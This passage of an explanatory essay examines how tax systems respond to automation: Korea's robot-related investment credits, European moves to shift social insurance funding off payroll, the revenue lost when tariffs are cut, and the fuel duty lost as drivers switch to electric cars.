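Company accounts don't record robots separately, so the economists measured investment in all fixed assets, such as machines, buildings and software. They matched firms that lost part of the credit with small firms in the same industry that kept it and had similar assets, staff costs, investment and age. Such pairs exist because Korean law denies small-firm status to a company in a large business group, however small the company is. The sample excludes firms with operating profits above 300 billion won, which also faced the higher corporate tax rate.

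They then split the sample by how easily firms could raise money, using an index based on size and age because young and small firms usually find it harder to borrow. The table shows how affected firms changed relative to firms that kept the full credit. Figures in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| | All affected firms | Financially unconstrained | Financially constrained |
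|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, points of total assets | −2.8 | (+0.3) | −5.5 |
| Number of employees | (+2%) | +4% | (+2%) |
| Total staff costs | (0%) | (+1%) | (0%) |
| Sales | (+1%) | +6% | (+1%) |
| Operating profit | (+6%) | +19% | (+3%) |

Constrained firms cut investment heavily and did not clearly hire more people. Unconstrained firms kept investing and increased their staff by about 4 percent.

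Holtmann and colleagues write in their abstract that affected firms increased employment, while ITIF reports an insignificant average effect. Braun's tables support ITIF. The average rise is 2.0 percent with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with no change, and the abstract's statement holds only for the unconstrained firms. The evidence that the two groups of firms differ is also weak, because the gap between their employment estimates is 2.4 points, with a standard error that works out at about 3.6 points.

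Other evidence suggests that some firms really did hire. Kang and colleagues, using different data, found that employment rose about 3.8 percent at firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, and that earnings per worker were lower. Braun also found that unconstrained firms employed more people without a clear increase in total pay, so the new jobs were probably low-paid.

Braun's interpretation is that unconstrained firms replaced robots with people, and that the old credit had led them to buy more robots than made business sense. The rise in their sales and profits would then come from spending money better. But nobody observed whether these firms bought fewer robots, and their total investment didn't fall. They may have been growing faster for other reasons and hired people to meet demand.

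A further test examined whether the change in investment caused the higher sales and profits. It can't show this for unconstrained firms, because the reform explained almost none of the change in their investment. The first-stage *F*, which measures the strength of that relationship, was 0.19, and economists usually look for at least 10.

Total pay matters more to public finances than the number of jobs, and staff costs did not clearly rise in any group. The reform therefore brought in little extra labor tax, at least from the firms in the sample. The government gained directly by giving out less credit. If large firms spent 100 on equipment before the reform, the government gave up 3 in tax. If they spent 70 afterward, it gave up 0.7, a saving of 2.3 before subtracting any tax it would have collected on profits from the equipment they no longer bought.

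### Japan's credit for equipment

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, studied the opposite case in Japan, a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity, using newly collected records of which firms adopted robots. Firms that qualified for the credit adopted more robots. Firms that adopted robots did not reduce their workforce, and one to three years later they employed more people and sold more.

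Studies in both countries find that tax credits change how many robots firms buy. Their results on jobs seem to conflict, since the Korean study suggests that robots replace workers and the Japanese one suggests that they create work. The Japanese result on jobs is less direct than the result on adoption, because it follows firms after they buy robots, and firms tend to buy machines when they expect to grow. A firm that expands with the help of robots may also take orders from competitors, which then employ fewer people. Neither study measures jobs across the whole economy.

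Japan's government explicitly promoted machines as an answer to labor shortages. *設備投資に係る新たな固定資産税特例について* (2018), a briefing by the economy ministry (METI) on property tax relief for new equipment, cites these shortages along with the low birth rate and aging population. Labor productivity rose 6 percent at small manufacturers between 2009 and 2016, compared with 32 percent at large ones, and small firms had especially old equipment.

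### Korea's return to subsidies

Korea soon moved in the same direction, replacing its separate credits for particular kinds of equipment with an integrated investment credit that covers business assets generally, with exceptions such as land, buildings and vehicles, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*. By July 2021 Moon's finance minister, Hong Nam-ki, was defending new tax support for industry by arguing that major countries were in unlimited competition over technology, Kim reports in *Hong Nam-ki*.

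Like Moon's government, the government of Lee Jae-myung, who became president in 2025, needed revenue. Its first tax plan, which it expected to raise about 8.2 trillion won, reversed an earlier cut in corporate tax but also added AI to the strategic technologies that receive the most generous support (Samil PwC, *2025년 세제개편안*, 2025). Parliament approved the reform in December 2025, and corporate tax rose by one percentage point in every bracket (KPMG, 2025). The government also let a temporary investment credit and other tax breaks expire, which together would raise 4.6 trillion won over five years (Asia Economy, *Ministry of Economy and Finance Announces Next Year's Tax Reform Plan*).

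In August 2026 the finance ministry proposed a tax credit for goods made in Korea, including parts for AI robots, according to Samil PwC's *2026년 세제개편안* (2026). Both Moon and Lee raised corporate tax to pay for their programs. Moon's reform also made automation equipment more expensive, while Lee's plans subsidize AI and the production of robots. Governments with the same need for money can therefore adopt opposite policies on automation, depending on which tax breaks they protect.

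Lee took a different view as opposition leader in 2024. He proposed a charge on AI and robots to preserve people's purchasing power if they lost their jobs, according to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion article by Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of ITIF. Proposals for a token tax, which would apply to AI systems' output rather than equipment, were also gaining support in Seoul. Atkinson and Kim instead want an investment credit of 10 percent for firms of every size and 25 percent for strategic technologies.

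The argument became more concrete when the carmaker Hyundai announced plans to use humanoid robots in its factories and its union objected. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* (2026) reports that Lee, as president, has repeatedly called AI adoption unavoidable and has emphasized wider access to training.

### Can an aging country afford to slow automation?

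Atkinson and Kim argue against a robot tax mainly because Korea is aging faster than almost any other country. When a smaller share of the population works, each worker has to produce more to keep average income the same. If the share falls from 50 to 40 percent, for example, output per worker has to rise by a quarter. Aging also hurts a budget that depends on labor taxes, since fewer people pay contributions while more draw pensions.

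South Korea's productivity growth has already slowed. According to ITIF, output per hour grew by more than 3 percent a year in the early 2000s but by only about 1 percent in recent years, and its level is 70 to 75 percent of the American one. ITIF also argues that companies under pressure to automate less will move production abroad, and that Chinese factories are already installing more robots than the rest of the world combined. ITIF is an advocate on this issue, but even if its argument is wrong, Korea's workforce is shrinking, so the country needs productivity growth to maintain its output.

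The 2018 cut is nevertheless poor evidence that less generous tax credits endanger an aging economy. Korea had about 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, three years after the cut, and 1,012 in 2023, the highest density in the world in both years. If Braun is right that the credit paid for robots of little value, the cut saved public money and reduced output only slightly.

Factory robots also do little for services, which employ about two thirds of Korean workers. Productivity has grown much more slowly in services than in manufacturing, and software could raise it more than robots can. A tax on AI services would therefore probably harm an aging economy more than a lower credit for factory equipment would.

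An aging country can trim its subsidies for machines, but holding back automation for long would cost more each year as the workforce shrank. More and more of the machines it discouraged would have done jobs that employers could not fill. Korea never tested such a lasting policy, because its government widened the credit about a year after cutting it.

Political pressure to slow automation persists even as Korea ages. The benefits of higher output per worker spread across the whole country, including its pensioners, while the losses fall on workers in particular factories. A shortage of nurses does little to help a car worker in their fifties who loses their job to a robot, unless that worker can retrain. Evidence of such losses in Korea is limited so far. ITIF cites an OECD analysis that found no clear sign that AI had reduced overall employment, though some younger workers and people in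 routine jobs were under pressure. Korea also lacks the frequent layoff data that would show a change quickly.

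## Moving social insurance off the payroll

South Korea made machines slightly more expensive for reasons that had little to do with taxes on work. Several European governments, by contrast, changed their tax systems because contributions on wages no longer comfortably covered social insurance or made workers too expensive. France turned to taxes on other kinds of income, Italy and Denmark to taxes on firms' value added, and Germany to taxes on consumer spending. None of the four acted because of machines. In West Germany and Austria, ministers proposed a new base for employers' contributions explicitly because machines were replacing workers, but neither country adopted it.

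### France: a tax on almost every kind of income

In 1991 contributions still supplied 86.8 percent of the money for French social security, according to figures on the communist website Initiative communiste. The prime minister, Michel Rocard, had told parliament the previous November why he wanted to change this. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1990) records his argument that contributions harmed employment because they rested mainly on wages. He said they also took a larger share of low and middle incomes than of high ones, because they applied only up to a pay ceiling and people could deduct them from taxable income. His third objection was that they paid for benefits such as family allowances, which went to the whole population regardless of wages.

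Rocard responded with the general social contribution (CSG), a tax of 1.1 percent on wages, pensions, unemployment benefits and income from property and savings. The money went to the family allowance fund. In exchange, the government abolished a 0.4 percent levy on taxable income and cut pension contributions by 1.1 percent of pay plus a flat 42 francs a month. An employee earning 7,000 francs a month therefore paid 77 francs in CSG and saved 119 francs in contributions, but could not deduct the new tax from taxable income. Rocard expected about four in five employees to pay slightly less than before.

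The national planning office had already recommended a proportional charge on all income in 1981, and Rocard counted more than thirty reports on social security funding since 1945.

The right attacked the CSG as a new tax, while Communists and trade unions feared that it would reduce employers' contributions. The head of the CGT, a large union federation, said that was the long-term aim, according to Initiative communiste. Rocard's government passed the bill under article 49.3 of the constitution, which allows a government to adopt a law without a vote unless parliament brings the government down. The right then put forward a motion of no confidence and the Communists voted for it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le legs à la Sécu du père de la CSG*. The motion won 284 votes, five short of the majority it needed, CGT Finances, the union's finance ministry branch, reports.

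The CSG rate on earnings rose from 3.4 percent in 1997 to 7.5 percent in 1998 and 9.2 percent in 2018 (Institut des politiques publiques, *Contribution sociale généralisée (CSG) sur les revenus d'activité*). These increases mostly replaced contributions that employees had paid for health and unemployment insurance. Revenue grew from €76.3 billion in 2006 (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Une nouvelle race d'impôt*) to €141.6 billion in 2022 (CGT Finances, *CSG*). By 2009, contributions supplied only 67.3 percent of social security funding.

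The CSG reduced France's dependence on wages less than these numbers suggest, because earnings are still the largest part of what it taxes. The change mattered more for people without earnings, such as pensioners, who now help pay for health care. As a result, the tax base does not shrink one for one when people retire. But pensioners also vote, and their rates have stayed below the rate on earnings. In December 2018, after the yellow-vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron canceled that year's rate increase for pensioners on less than €2,000 a month.

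The CSG mainly replaced employee contributions, so it did little to change employers' labor costs and probably had little effect on automation. Dufour explains in *La diversité des ressources de la Sécurité sociale* that employers got separate reductions in their own contributions, and that other taxes made up for the lost revenue.

France also tried to limit spending. Pensions now rise with prices instead of wages, private-sector pensions depend on a worker's best 25 years instead of the best 10, and reforms raised the minimum retirement age from 60 to 62. DREES's *La protection sociale depuis 1959* (2023), from the health ministry's statistics office, notes that the average pension kept rising anyway, because each generation had earned more than the last. The number of pensioners also grew as baby boomers retired and people lived longer.

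### Two firms with the same value added

A government can also keep the employer's contribution but calculate it from something other than pay. The usual candidate is the firm's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms. Value added includes wages, contributions, interest, profit and depreciation.

*Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016) summarizes studies of this idea for Austria. According to one, a levy of 11.6 percent on value added would have raised as much in 2005 as all the payroll charges on employers, which came to 29.3 percent of pay. The table applies these rates to two invented firms, each with a value added of 100.

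| | Firm A, many workers | Firm B, few workers | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total pay | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Payroll levy (29.3% of pay) | 17.6 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
| Value-added levy (11.6% of value added) | 11.6 | 11.6 | 23.2 |

The government collects almost the same amount either way, but Firm A's bill falls by a third and Firm B's nearly doubles.

Suppose Firm A buys machines and cuts its total pay from 60 to 30, while its value added stays at 100. The payroll levy would then raise 8.8 from the firm instead of 17.6, while the value-added levy would still raise 11.6.

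The choice of levy also affects whether the firm buys the machines. Under the payroll levy, Firm A saves 30 in wages and 8.8 in contributions, so it gains if the machines cost less than 38.8 a year. Under the value-added levy it saves only the wages, so the machines have to cost less than 30. Machines costing between 30 and 38.8 would replace workers only because of the payroll levy. Such machines are close to the "so-so" automation that Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

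The levy works less well for AI that a firm rents, because a subscription is a purchase from another firm and so reduces value added. If Firm A replaced the same workers with software costing 25 a year, its value added would fall to 75 and its levy to 8.7. It would gain from switching as long as the software cost less than about 33.9. The government would recover the difference from a domestic software company, which would owe the levy on its own value added, but not from a foreign one. Schratzenstaller and colleagues raise this problem for license fees, rents and leasing payments that go abroad. Europe uses so much American AI that the lost revenue could be large today.

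### Italy and Denmark: taxing firms' value added

Italy introduced a levy of this kind in January 1998. The country had provided health care to all residents since 1978 but still financed that care partly through contributions based on pay. The regional tax on productive activities (IRAP) replaced those contributions, along with a local income tax, a municipal business tax and several smaller charges, according to Mondaq (1998). The government wanted to simplify business taxation and give the regions, which run the health service, a tax of their own. The standard rate was 4.25 percent and later fell to 3.9 percent. Firms could not deduct wages or interest.

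A firm could therefore owe IRAP in a year when it lost money. A firm with value added of 100, wages of 90 and interest of 15 lost 5 and still paid 4.25 in tax. Small firms and self-employed professionals objected strongly, and years of lawsuits followed. The Constitutional Court upheld the tax in 2001, reasoning that a business can be able to pay without making a profit, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Public bodies* explains. An Italian bank then sought a refund under European law and lost in 2006.

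*Ancora sulle questioni dell'IRAP* (2015) uses company accounts and finds evidence that firms passed IRAP on to customers through higher prices, and that business investment suffered in regions that raised the rate. If that is right, consumers paid part of a tax that lawmakers had aimed at firms.

Italy gradually reduced the part of IRAP that fell on labor. From 2007 governments let firms deduct a growing share of their labor costs, and since 2015 firms have been able to deduct the full cost of permanent employees. Istat, the statistical office, estimated in *The effects of tax provisions on enterprises* that this would lower the 2016 tax bill of about 40 percent of companies. For a firm with only permanent staff, IRAP is now a tax on profit and interest, which in principle favors workers over machines. But around the same time the government also introduced extra depreciation, which let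 firms deduct more than they had paid for new equipment. It wanted to encourage both hiring and investment, not to hold back machines. Many individuals no longer pay IRAP at all, according to the tax adviser Taxing.it (2026).

Denmark's version lasted four years and was meant to make Danish companies more competitive by lowering their labor costs. A law of December 1987 created the labor market contribution, known as Ambi, which took effect on January 1, 1988. It replaced several contributions that employers had paid for their staff with a 2.5 percent charge on roughly the same base as VAT.

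Importers were the main opponents. They paid no Ambi when goods crossed the border, but had to pay it on the full price of their first sale in Denmark, with no earlier payment to deduct. Two of them, Dansk Denkavit and Poulsen Trading, sued to recover what they had paid in 1988 and 1989. The European Court of Justice ruled for them in its *Judgment of the Court of 31 March 1992*. European law forbids member states from levying a second general sales tax alongside VAT, and Ambi was too similar to VAT. According to VATupdate's *Flashback on ECJ cases C-200/90 (Dansk Denkavit and Poulsen Trading)*, Ambi applied to nearly all business activity, and the authorities assessed it in the same way as VAT.

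IRAP passed the same legal test because firms calculate it from their yearly accounts. The court considered that IRAP taxes the net value of production, so it is not proportional to the price of each sale, and did not think its design ensured that consumers would bear it. The legal difference is narrow, and Schratzenstaller and colleagues describe the IRAP ruling as controversial.

Denmark had already abolished Ambi in January 1992, shortly before it lost the case, and had raised VAT from 22 to 25 percent. The authorities then refused to refund some companies, claiming that refunds would be "unjust enrichment", as Tax Journal's *Lady & Kid A/S v Skatteministeriet (and related appeals)* reports. They argued that the companies had already gained from the end of the old contributions. In 2011 the court allowed such refusals only where a firm had passed the tax directly on to its customers. Denmark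 had spent four years moving a charge off the payroll, but in 1994 it introduced a new one on people's pay and reused the name "labor market contribution". The rate is now 8 percent.

### Germany: higher VAT for lower contributions

In January 2007 Germany raised its standard VAT rate from 16 to 19 percent. Its budget deficit had been above the EU limit of 3 percent of GDP every year from 2002 to 2005, and unemployment was high. The government used the revenue from one of the three extra points to lower unemployment insurance contributions and the rest for federal and state budgets. VAT revenue rose by roughly €23 billion in the first year.

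The contribution rate fell from 6.5 to 4.2 percent of wages, partly because the employment agency was also spending less. Employers and workers share the contribution equally, so an employer's costs fell by a little over 1 percent of pay, but the pension contribution rose by 0.4 points at the same time. If German firms had reacted as strongly as the Norwegian ones that Ku and colleagues studied, the net cut would have increased employment by roughly 1 percent and had a barely noticeable effect on automation.

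In 2005, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats campaigned for a two-point VAT rise. The Social Democrats attacked it as a "Merkel tax", then formed a coalition with her party that agreed on a three-point rise. Critics mainly objected that VAT takes a larger share of income from poor households, including pensioners and unemployed people who gained nothing from lower contributions.

If foreign companies supply the software that replaces workers, VAT has an advantage over a levy on value added because it applies to what people in the country buy, wherever the work took place. This is also why it has helped many poorer countries replace lost tariff revenue.

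German lawmakers have also shrunk the payroll base themselves. Schmähl (2009) points to the rule that exempts wages from contributions when employees convert them into pension savings. A shrinking payroll base therefore isn't always due to technology.

### Should machines pay contributions?

The German debate over basing employers' contributions on something other than wages began soon after the 1957 pension reform and at first concerned small businesses. Scherf's *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung* describes their representatives' complaints that payroll contributions favored big companies with a lot of equipment. A study for the economics ministry confirmed that small firms usually relied more on labor, but its author opposed a new base because he thought it would abandon the insurance principle that benefits depend on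 contributions. The government reached much the same conclusion in 1965.

In 1979 Herbert Ehrenberg, the Social Democratic labor minister, reopened the question. He thought it logical that machines, figuratively speaking, should one day pay some of the contributions. His supporters argued that payroll contributions made labor expensive, so firms replaced workers with machines. Total pay would then grow more slowly than the economy, leaving a relatively smaller contribution base to support a growing number of pensioners. They wanted to calculate employers' contributions from value added but keep workers' own contributions, which determine their pensions, tied to wages.

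Newspapers and opponents called the proposal a "machine tax". Critics expected it to lower growth and weaken exports, and one argued that a firm that delayed saving labor might later have to close, eliminating all its jobs. Supporters replied that they did not want to obstruct modernization, which Germany needed as an exporter with few raw materials and an aging population. Ehrenberg said that investment to expand production would continue as before and that only investment that cut jobs would become less profitable. His plan would thus remove a tax advantage for replacing workers and slightly slow such investment, though he did not describe it as a brake on technology.

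In one simulation for West Germany, a value-added contribution to pension insurance had only a small effect, creating about 25,000 extra jobs between 1972 and 1982 and reducing private investment by about 0.1 percent. The levy would also have missed its supposed target. Most German manufacturers would have paid less, because they still employed many people, while energy suppliers, banks, farms and landlords would have paid more. Austrian estimates showed a similar pattern. If a value-added levy had replaced all payroll charges on Austrian employers in 2005, the energy industry's bill would have risen from 6.8 to 11.6 percent of its value added, and its operating surplus would have fallen by about a third.

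The financial case for the change depended on the labor share. If a levy on value added and a levy on pay start out raising the same amount, the levy on value added will raise more over time only if the labor share falls. Scherf notes that even some supporters saw no such fall in the data, and he concludes that the case against payroll contributions does not stand up to analysis of the whole economy. The West German labor share later fell from 73.5 percent in 1980 to 68.6 percent in 1986, which strengthened the supporters' case for a while. In Austria, private-sector value added grew 23 percent between 2000 and 2005 while pay grew 16 percent, so a levy on value added introduced in 2000 would have raised €900 million more by 2005 than the payroll charges did.

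The Social Democrats lost power in 1982, and the next government, like employers, rejected the idea. To deal with an aging population, Germany's pension advisory council, the Sozialbeirat (1986), instead gave priority to keeping pensions in step with workers' take-home pay and revising the federal grant to the pension fund. Parliament passed a reform along these lines in 1989.

### Austria tries twice

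Austrian trade unions called for a broader base for employers' contributions at their 1983 congress, and the social affairs minister, Alfred Dallinger, took up the German idea. Employers then paid about 30 percent of wages in payroll charges. Schwarz calculates in *Lohnunabhängige Sozialabgaben* that an average worker who cost an employer 260,000 schillings a year took home about 142,000.

Schwarz favored change but doubted the most dramatic arguments for it. The Austrian labor share had risen from about 50 to over 60 percent in thirty years, and had dipped by less than one point in the early 1980s. Wages were also steadier than profits, which matters for a fund that pays pensions out of each year's revenue. He therefore proposed starting with a small additional levy, perhaps to pay for family benefits. He thought it would at most slow the replacement of workers by machines.

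Opponents mocked Dallinger as a machine-breaker. According to the magazine Quart (2016), he wanted to collect the same amount of money from a new source. The government postponed any decision, and the idea faded after Dallinger died in a plane crash in February 1989.

The idea of a value-added levy returned in Austria in the 2010s, when digital technology had revived the fear that firms would need fewer workers. The business chamber WKÖ (2015) welcomed the levy's absence from that year's tax reform. In 2016 the new Social Democratic chancellor, Christian Kern, raised it again and warned that ignoring such questions was "dynamite for our society", as Kontrast.at's *Wertschöpfungsabgabe* reports. His side wanted a pilot scheme covering only the employers' contribution to the family benefits fund. It also wanted to exclude depreciation from the base, which would make the levy less like a tax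 on equipment.

Schratzenstaller and colleagues found no sign that Austria was losing jobs covered by social insurance, though part-time work was growing and the labor share had fallen over the long run. They could not say whether the levy would create jobs overall. Cheaper labor would encourage hiring at first, but lower investment could reduce it later, and earlier simulations had produced opposite results. They also noted that multinational companies can shift profits abroad much more easily than wages, so the new base might be less reliable than the old one.

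Kern's coalition partner, the conservative People's Party, refused outright, a decision Tögel reports with approval in *Die Roten und die Wertschöpfungsabgabe*. Berger, Strohner and Thomas (2017) argued in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand* that the levy would hold back investment in a country that already collected 43.4 percent of GDP in taxes and contributions. The European Parliament voted down a tax on robots in February 2017, and Kern lost the election that autumn. Austria kept lowering the family fund contribution without replacing it with a new levy. In 2026 Markus Koza, a Green member of parliament, said that about 80 percent of public revenue still came from work and consumption (Parlament Österreich, *Kurze Debatte über einen Fristsetzungsantrag*).

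### What set off the reforms, and how long they took

Unemployment and labor costs helped motivate the shift away from payroll funding in France and Germany, and competitiveness did in Denmark. Germany's deficit determined the size of its VAT increase. Aging populations strengthened the case for change in all of these debates, but usually led governments to change pension rules as well as taxes. Technology was a central argument only in the failed German and Austrian proposals.

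IRAP and Ambi had nearly the same base as the levy that Ehrenberg and Dallinger wanted. Italy presented IRAP as a simpler business tax, Denmark presented Ambi as help for exporters, and both became law. The name "machine tax" probably hurt the proposals in Germany and Austria, although they also faced hostile coalition partners and industries that stood to lose. A government may find it easier to protect its revenue from automation if it doesn't mention automation.

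In these cases, dependence on labor taxes led governments to look for other revenue and to make workers cheaper to employ. None of them tried to slow technology. Cuts to employers' contributions slightly weakened the incentive to automate, but governments made those cuts to increase employment.

The labor share changed slowly in these decades, which gave governments time. Germany took about 14 months to go from a coalition agreement to a higher VAT rate. France took nine years to go from its planning office's recommendation to a 1.1 percent tax, and another 27 to raise the rate to 9.2 percent. If AI reduced total pay within a few years, governments would probably raise existing tax rates first, because creating a new tax base would take too long. In Germany or France, one of the quickest options would be to raise the contribution rate on the remaining wages, which would give firms another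 reason to replace workers.

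## Tariffs and fuel duty: two tax bases that shrank

The European governments that shifted social insurance funding away from payroll taxes acted before their wage base had shrunk much. Tariff revenue has already shrunk in most of the world, and fuel duty revenue is starting to. Governments give up tariff revenue when they open their countries to trade, and they give up fuel duty revenue when they promote electric cars, because the duty is charged on each liter of petrol or diesel.

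Governments resisted free trade and electric cars less than we would expect if they protect the tax bases they depend on. Some kept tariffs until they had another tax in place, while most governments that promoted electric cars accepted the loss of fuel duty at first and started charging drivers later.

### Why poor countries taxed trade

Customs officers can collect a tariff by watching a few large shipments at a few ports and border posts. Cagé and Gadenne (2018) explain in *Tax Revenues and the Fiscal Cost of Trade Liberalization, 1792-2006* that to tax income or sales inside a poor country, officials have to keep track of farmers whose earnings are hard to observe and small firms that often don't comply. Tariffs do more economic harm than most domestic taxes, partly because they shelter local producers from competition, but they were the easiest tax for a state with few tax inspectors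 to collect. Ports gave such states a convenient place to collect tax, much as large employers later did in rich countries.

In the 1830s, taxes on trade made up nearly half of tax revenue in Britain and the United States, the only countries with data that early. In low-income countries, they still made up nearly 40 percent in the 1970s and 22 percent in the early 2000s, when the share in rich countries was about 2 percent.

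Rich countries reduced their reliance on trade taxes mostly by adding other taxes. Their trade taxes stayed at roughly the same share of GDP from 1860 to 1980 while income taxes, social contributions and VAT grew. In developing countries, trade taxes themselves fell, often before governments had built up other revenue to replace them.

### How much of the lost revenue came back

Cagé and Gadenne assembled tax records for 130 countries from 1792 to 2006. They looked for periods when trade tax revenue fell by at least 1 percent of GDP while imports held steady or grew as a share of GDP. The import condition excludes recessions, when tariff revenue drops because people buy less from abroad. For each period, Cagé and Gadenne counted how many years total tax revenue took to return to its starting share of GDP.

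In 1975, for example, Chile began replacing import quotas and high tariffs with a uniform 10 percent tariff. Trade taxes fell, but total tax revenue had returned to its earlier share of GDP by 1978. Another round of tariff cuts began in 1985 and lasted eight years. Total revenue had still not recovered by 2006, when the data end.

Across 99 such episodes, countries on average lost trade tax revenue worth 2.9 percent of GDP over 12 years. That was 58 percent of their trade tax revenue and 17 percent of their total tax revenue.

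| Episodes | Number | Share in which total tax revenue fell | Share with no recovery in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1969, nearly all in rich countries | 18 | About a quarter | None |
| Since 1970, rich countries | 2 | None | None |
| Since 1970, developing countries | 65 | More than half | Nearly a third |

Only two of the recent cases are in rich countries because, by 1970, most rich countries raised too little from tariffs to lose revenue worth 1 percent of GDP. The comparison with 1945–1969 is more informative. Rich countries were then cutting tariffs while expanding their welfare states, and most raised other taxes fast enough that total revenue never fell.

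The table probably overstates how well the developing countries did. Tax revenue normally rises as a share of GDP when a country develops, but the test only measures whether revenue returned to its old level. Aid and borrowing did not fill the gap everywhere, either. In nearly 30 percent of the recent episodes in developing countries, government spending fell as a share of GDP and had not recovered when the data ended.

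*Tax Revenue and (or?) Trade Liberalization* (Keen and Baunsgaard 2005), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used data for 111 countries over 25 years to estimate how many cents of other tax revenue a country gained for each dollar of trade tax it lost. Rich countries had clearly recovered the money. Middle-income countries recovered 45 to 60 cents, and close to the full dollar in periods when trade taxes were falling. Low-income countries recovered 30 cents at best. At that rate, a poor country that lost tariffs worth 3 percent of GDP would be left about 2 percent of GDP short.

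Baunsgaard and Keen (2010) later extended the data to 117 countries and 32 years, and again found full recovery in rich countries and strong recovery in middle-income ones. According to Cagé and Gadenne, recovery was still incomplete in low-income countries.

According to the IMF's country reports, low-income countries replaced little or none of the trade tax revenue they lost in the 1990s. Trade taxes fell by 0.6 percent of GDP and total tax revenue by 0.7 percent. The standard government statistics suggest that these countries lost little trade tax revenue and made up for it, but those statistics often cover only central government and sometimes count VAT collected at the border as a trade tax. IMF staff consider the country reports more reliable.

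### Replacing a tariff with a consumption tax

In theory, a government can replace a tariff without raising prices, as the IMF's *Dealing with the Revenue Consequences of Trade Reform* (2005) explains. Suppose people in a small country buy 100 shirts, 40 of them imported, and the world price is $10. With a 20 percent tariff, every shirt sells for $12, including the local ones, and the government collects $2 on each import, or $80. If it replaces the tariff with a 20 percent consumption tax, shirts still cost $12, but the government collects $2 on all 100 of them, or $200. Local producers lose because they now keep $10 per shirt instead of $12.

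But many producers in poor countries operate outside the tax system. If the 60 local shirts come from workshops that pay no tax, the government collects the consumption tax only on imports, so the tax is in effect a tariff and still raises $80.

Countries that cut tariffs varied widely in how much of the lost revenue they replaced. The IMF compared eight of them, from the year their tariffs peaked until 2000. Malawi, Uganda, Senegal and Jordan lost trade taxes worth 2.4 percent of GDP on average, but gained 3.9 percent of GDP from consumption taxes and 1.0 percent from income tax. Kenya, Sri Lanka, Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire lost 4.1 percent and gained almost nothing from other taxes. All eight had a VAT by 2000, and the difference was more in how well it worked. Senegal's had a single rate and few exemptions, while Egypt and Sri Lanka lost revenue through extensive exemptions.

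In a worldwide sample, *Revisiting the Relationship between Trade Liberalization and Taxation* (2021) finds that opening trade reduced tax revenue in the short term but not clearly in the medium term, and that the loss was smaller in countries that already had a VAT. Politics also seems to have mattered. *Tax revenue implications of trade liberalization in low-income countries*, which follows 35 countries from 1975 to 2006, reports that countries becoming democracies regained about 45 cents of each lost dollar in the long run, more than autocracies did.

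### Did treasuries hold on to tariffs?

Kubota (2005) argues in *Fiscal Constraints, Collection Costs, and Trade Policies* that trade barriers were so common mainly because governments needed the revenue. On this view, a government can afford to cut tariffs only after it has widened the rest of its tax base, and data for 27 developing countries support this. Latin American governments, for example, kept tariffs high in the late nineteenth century partly to pay for wars with their neighbors. Chile introduced an income tax in 1924–25 and began cutting tariffs in 1927. During a severe economic crisis in the early 1980s, it raised its uniform tariff to 35 percent, partly to repair the budget.

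Britain followed the same order. In 1842, when customs duties supplied more than a third of its tax revenue, the prime minister, Robert Peel, cut a wide range of tariffs and brought back the income tax to replace the lost revenue. The income tax raised more than he expected, which helped him abolish the tariffs on grain, known as the Corn Laws, from 1846.

The IMF's *Trade Conditionality Under Fund-Supported Programs, 1990–2004* (2005), which reviews 138 loan programs in 34 countries, notes that governments sometimes cut tariffs more slowly to protect their budgets while other taxes took effect. Thailand temporarily raised import surcharges for budget reasons in the late 1990s. An earlier IMF review, covering 59 countries from 1990 to 1993, found few reversals of trade reform, but slow progress on domestic taxes was one reason for them.

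The most precise evidence on timing comes from countries joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which requires new members to accept binding limits on their tariffs. *WTO Membership and the Shift to Consumption Taxes* (Buettner and Madzharova 2016) studies 97 mostly developing and formerly communist countries between 1990 and 2011. Joining the WTO reduced revenue from import duties by 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, and consumption taxes more than made up for it. The new taxes often came years before the tariff cuts, but only after negotiations to join had begun, so governments expected the loss and prepared for it. Buettner and Madzharova suggest that studies which only look for replacement revenue after tariffs fall may understate how much poor countries recovered. Cagé and Gadenne checked for this in their own data and found that only 6.9 percent of countries had raised enough beforehand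 to cover the loss, though they looked back just three years.

A government that no longer needs tariff revenue has less reason to defend its tariffs. According to *Dipping Reliance on Customs' Revenue*, customs duties supplied 30 to 35 percent of India's tax revenue in the 1990s and now supply less than 6 percent, which gives India's trade negotiators more freedom.

But many governments cut tariffs without replacing the lost revenue. The IMF found that in 34 of 69 low- and middle-income countries where the average tariff fell between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, trade taxes and total tax revenue both fell as a share of GDP. One possible explanation is pressure from lenders and trading partners to lower tariffs. Cagé and Gadenne found that countries with IMF loans were slightly more likely to lose revenue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some governments may also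 have wanted a smaller state.

All these studies of lost revenue leave out countries that never cut their tariffs because they feared the loss, and no such country appears among the 99 episodes. The studies therefore provide evidence of how governments behaved once they had decided to open to trade, but less evidence of how many put off the decision.

### How electric cars reduce fuel duty

People who drive petrol cars pay for roads through the price of each liter they buy, while people who charge an electric car at home don't. In Britain the average petrol or diesel driver pays about 6 pence a mile in fuel duty, so someone who drives 8,000 miles a year and switches to an electric car costs the Treasury about £480 a year.

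The British government collects more fuel duty when drivers switch to electric cars more slowly, and an official forecast gives a rough estimate of the gain. In November 2023, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the country's official budget forecasts, lowered the share of new cars it expected to be electric in 2027 from 67 to 38 percent. By then the government had postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and set sales targets for carmakers. The lower share raised the fuel duty forecast by an average of £0.7 billion a year, according to the OBR's *Updated electric vehicle assumptions and their fiscal implications* (2023). The forecast contains no evidence that ministers postponed the ban for the money, but they did have a financial reason to.

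### New Zealand's distance charge

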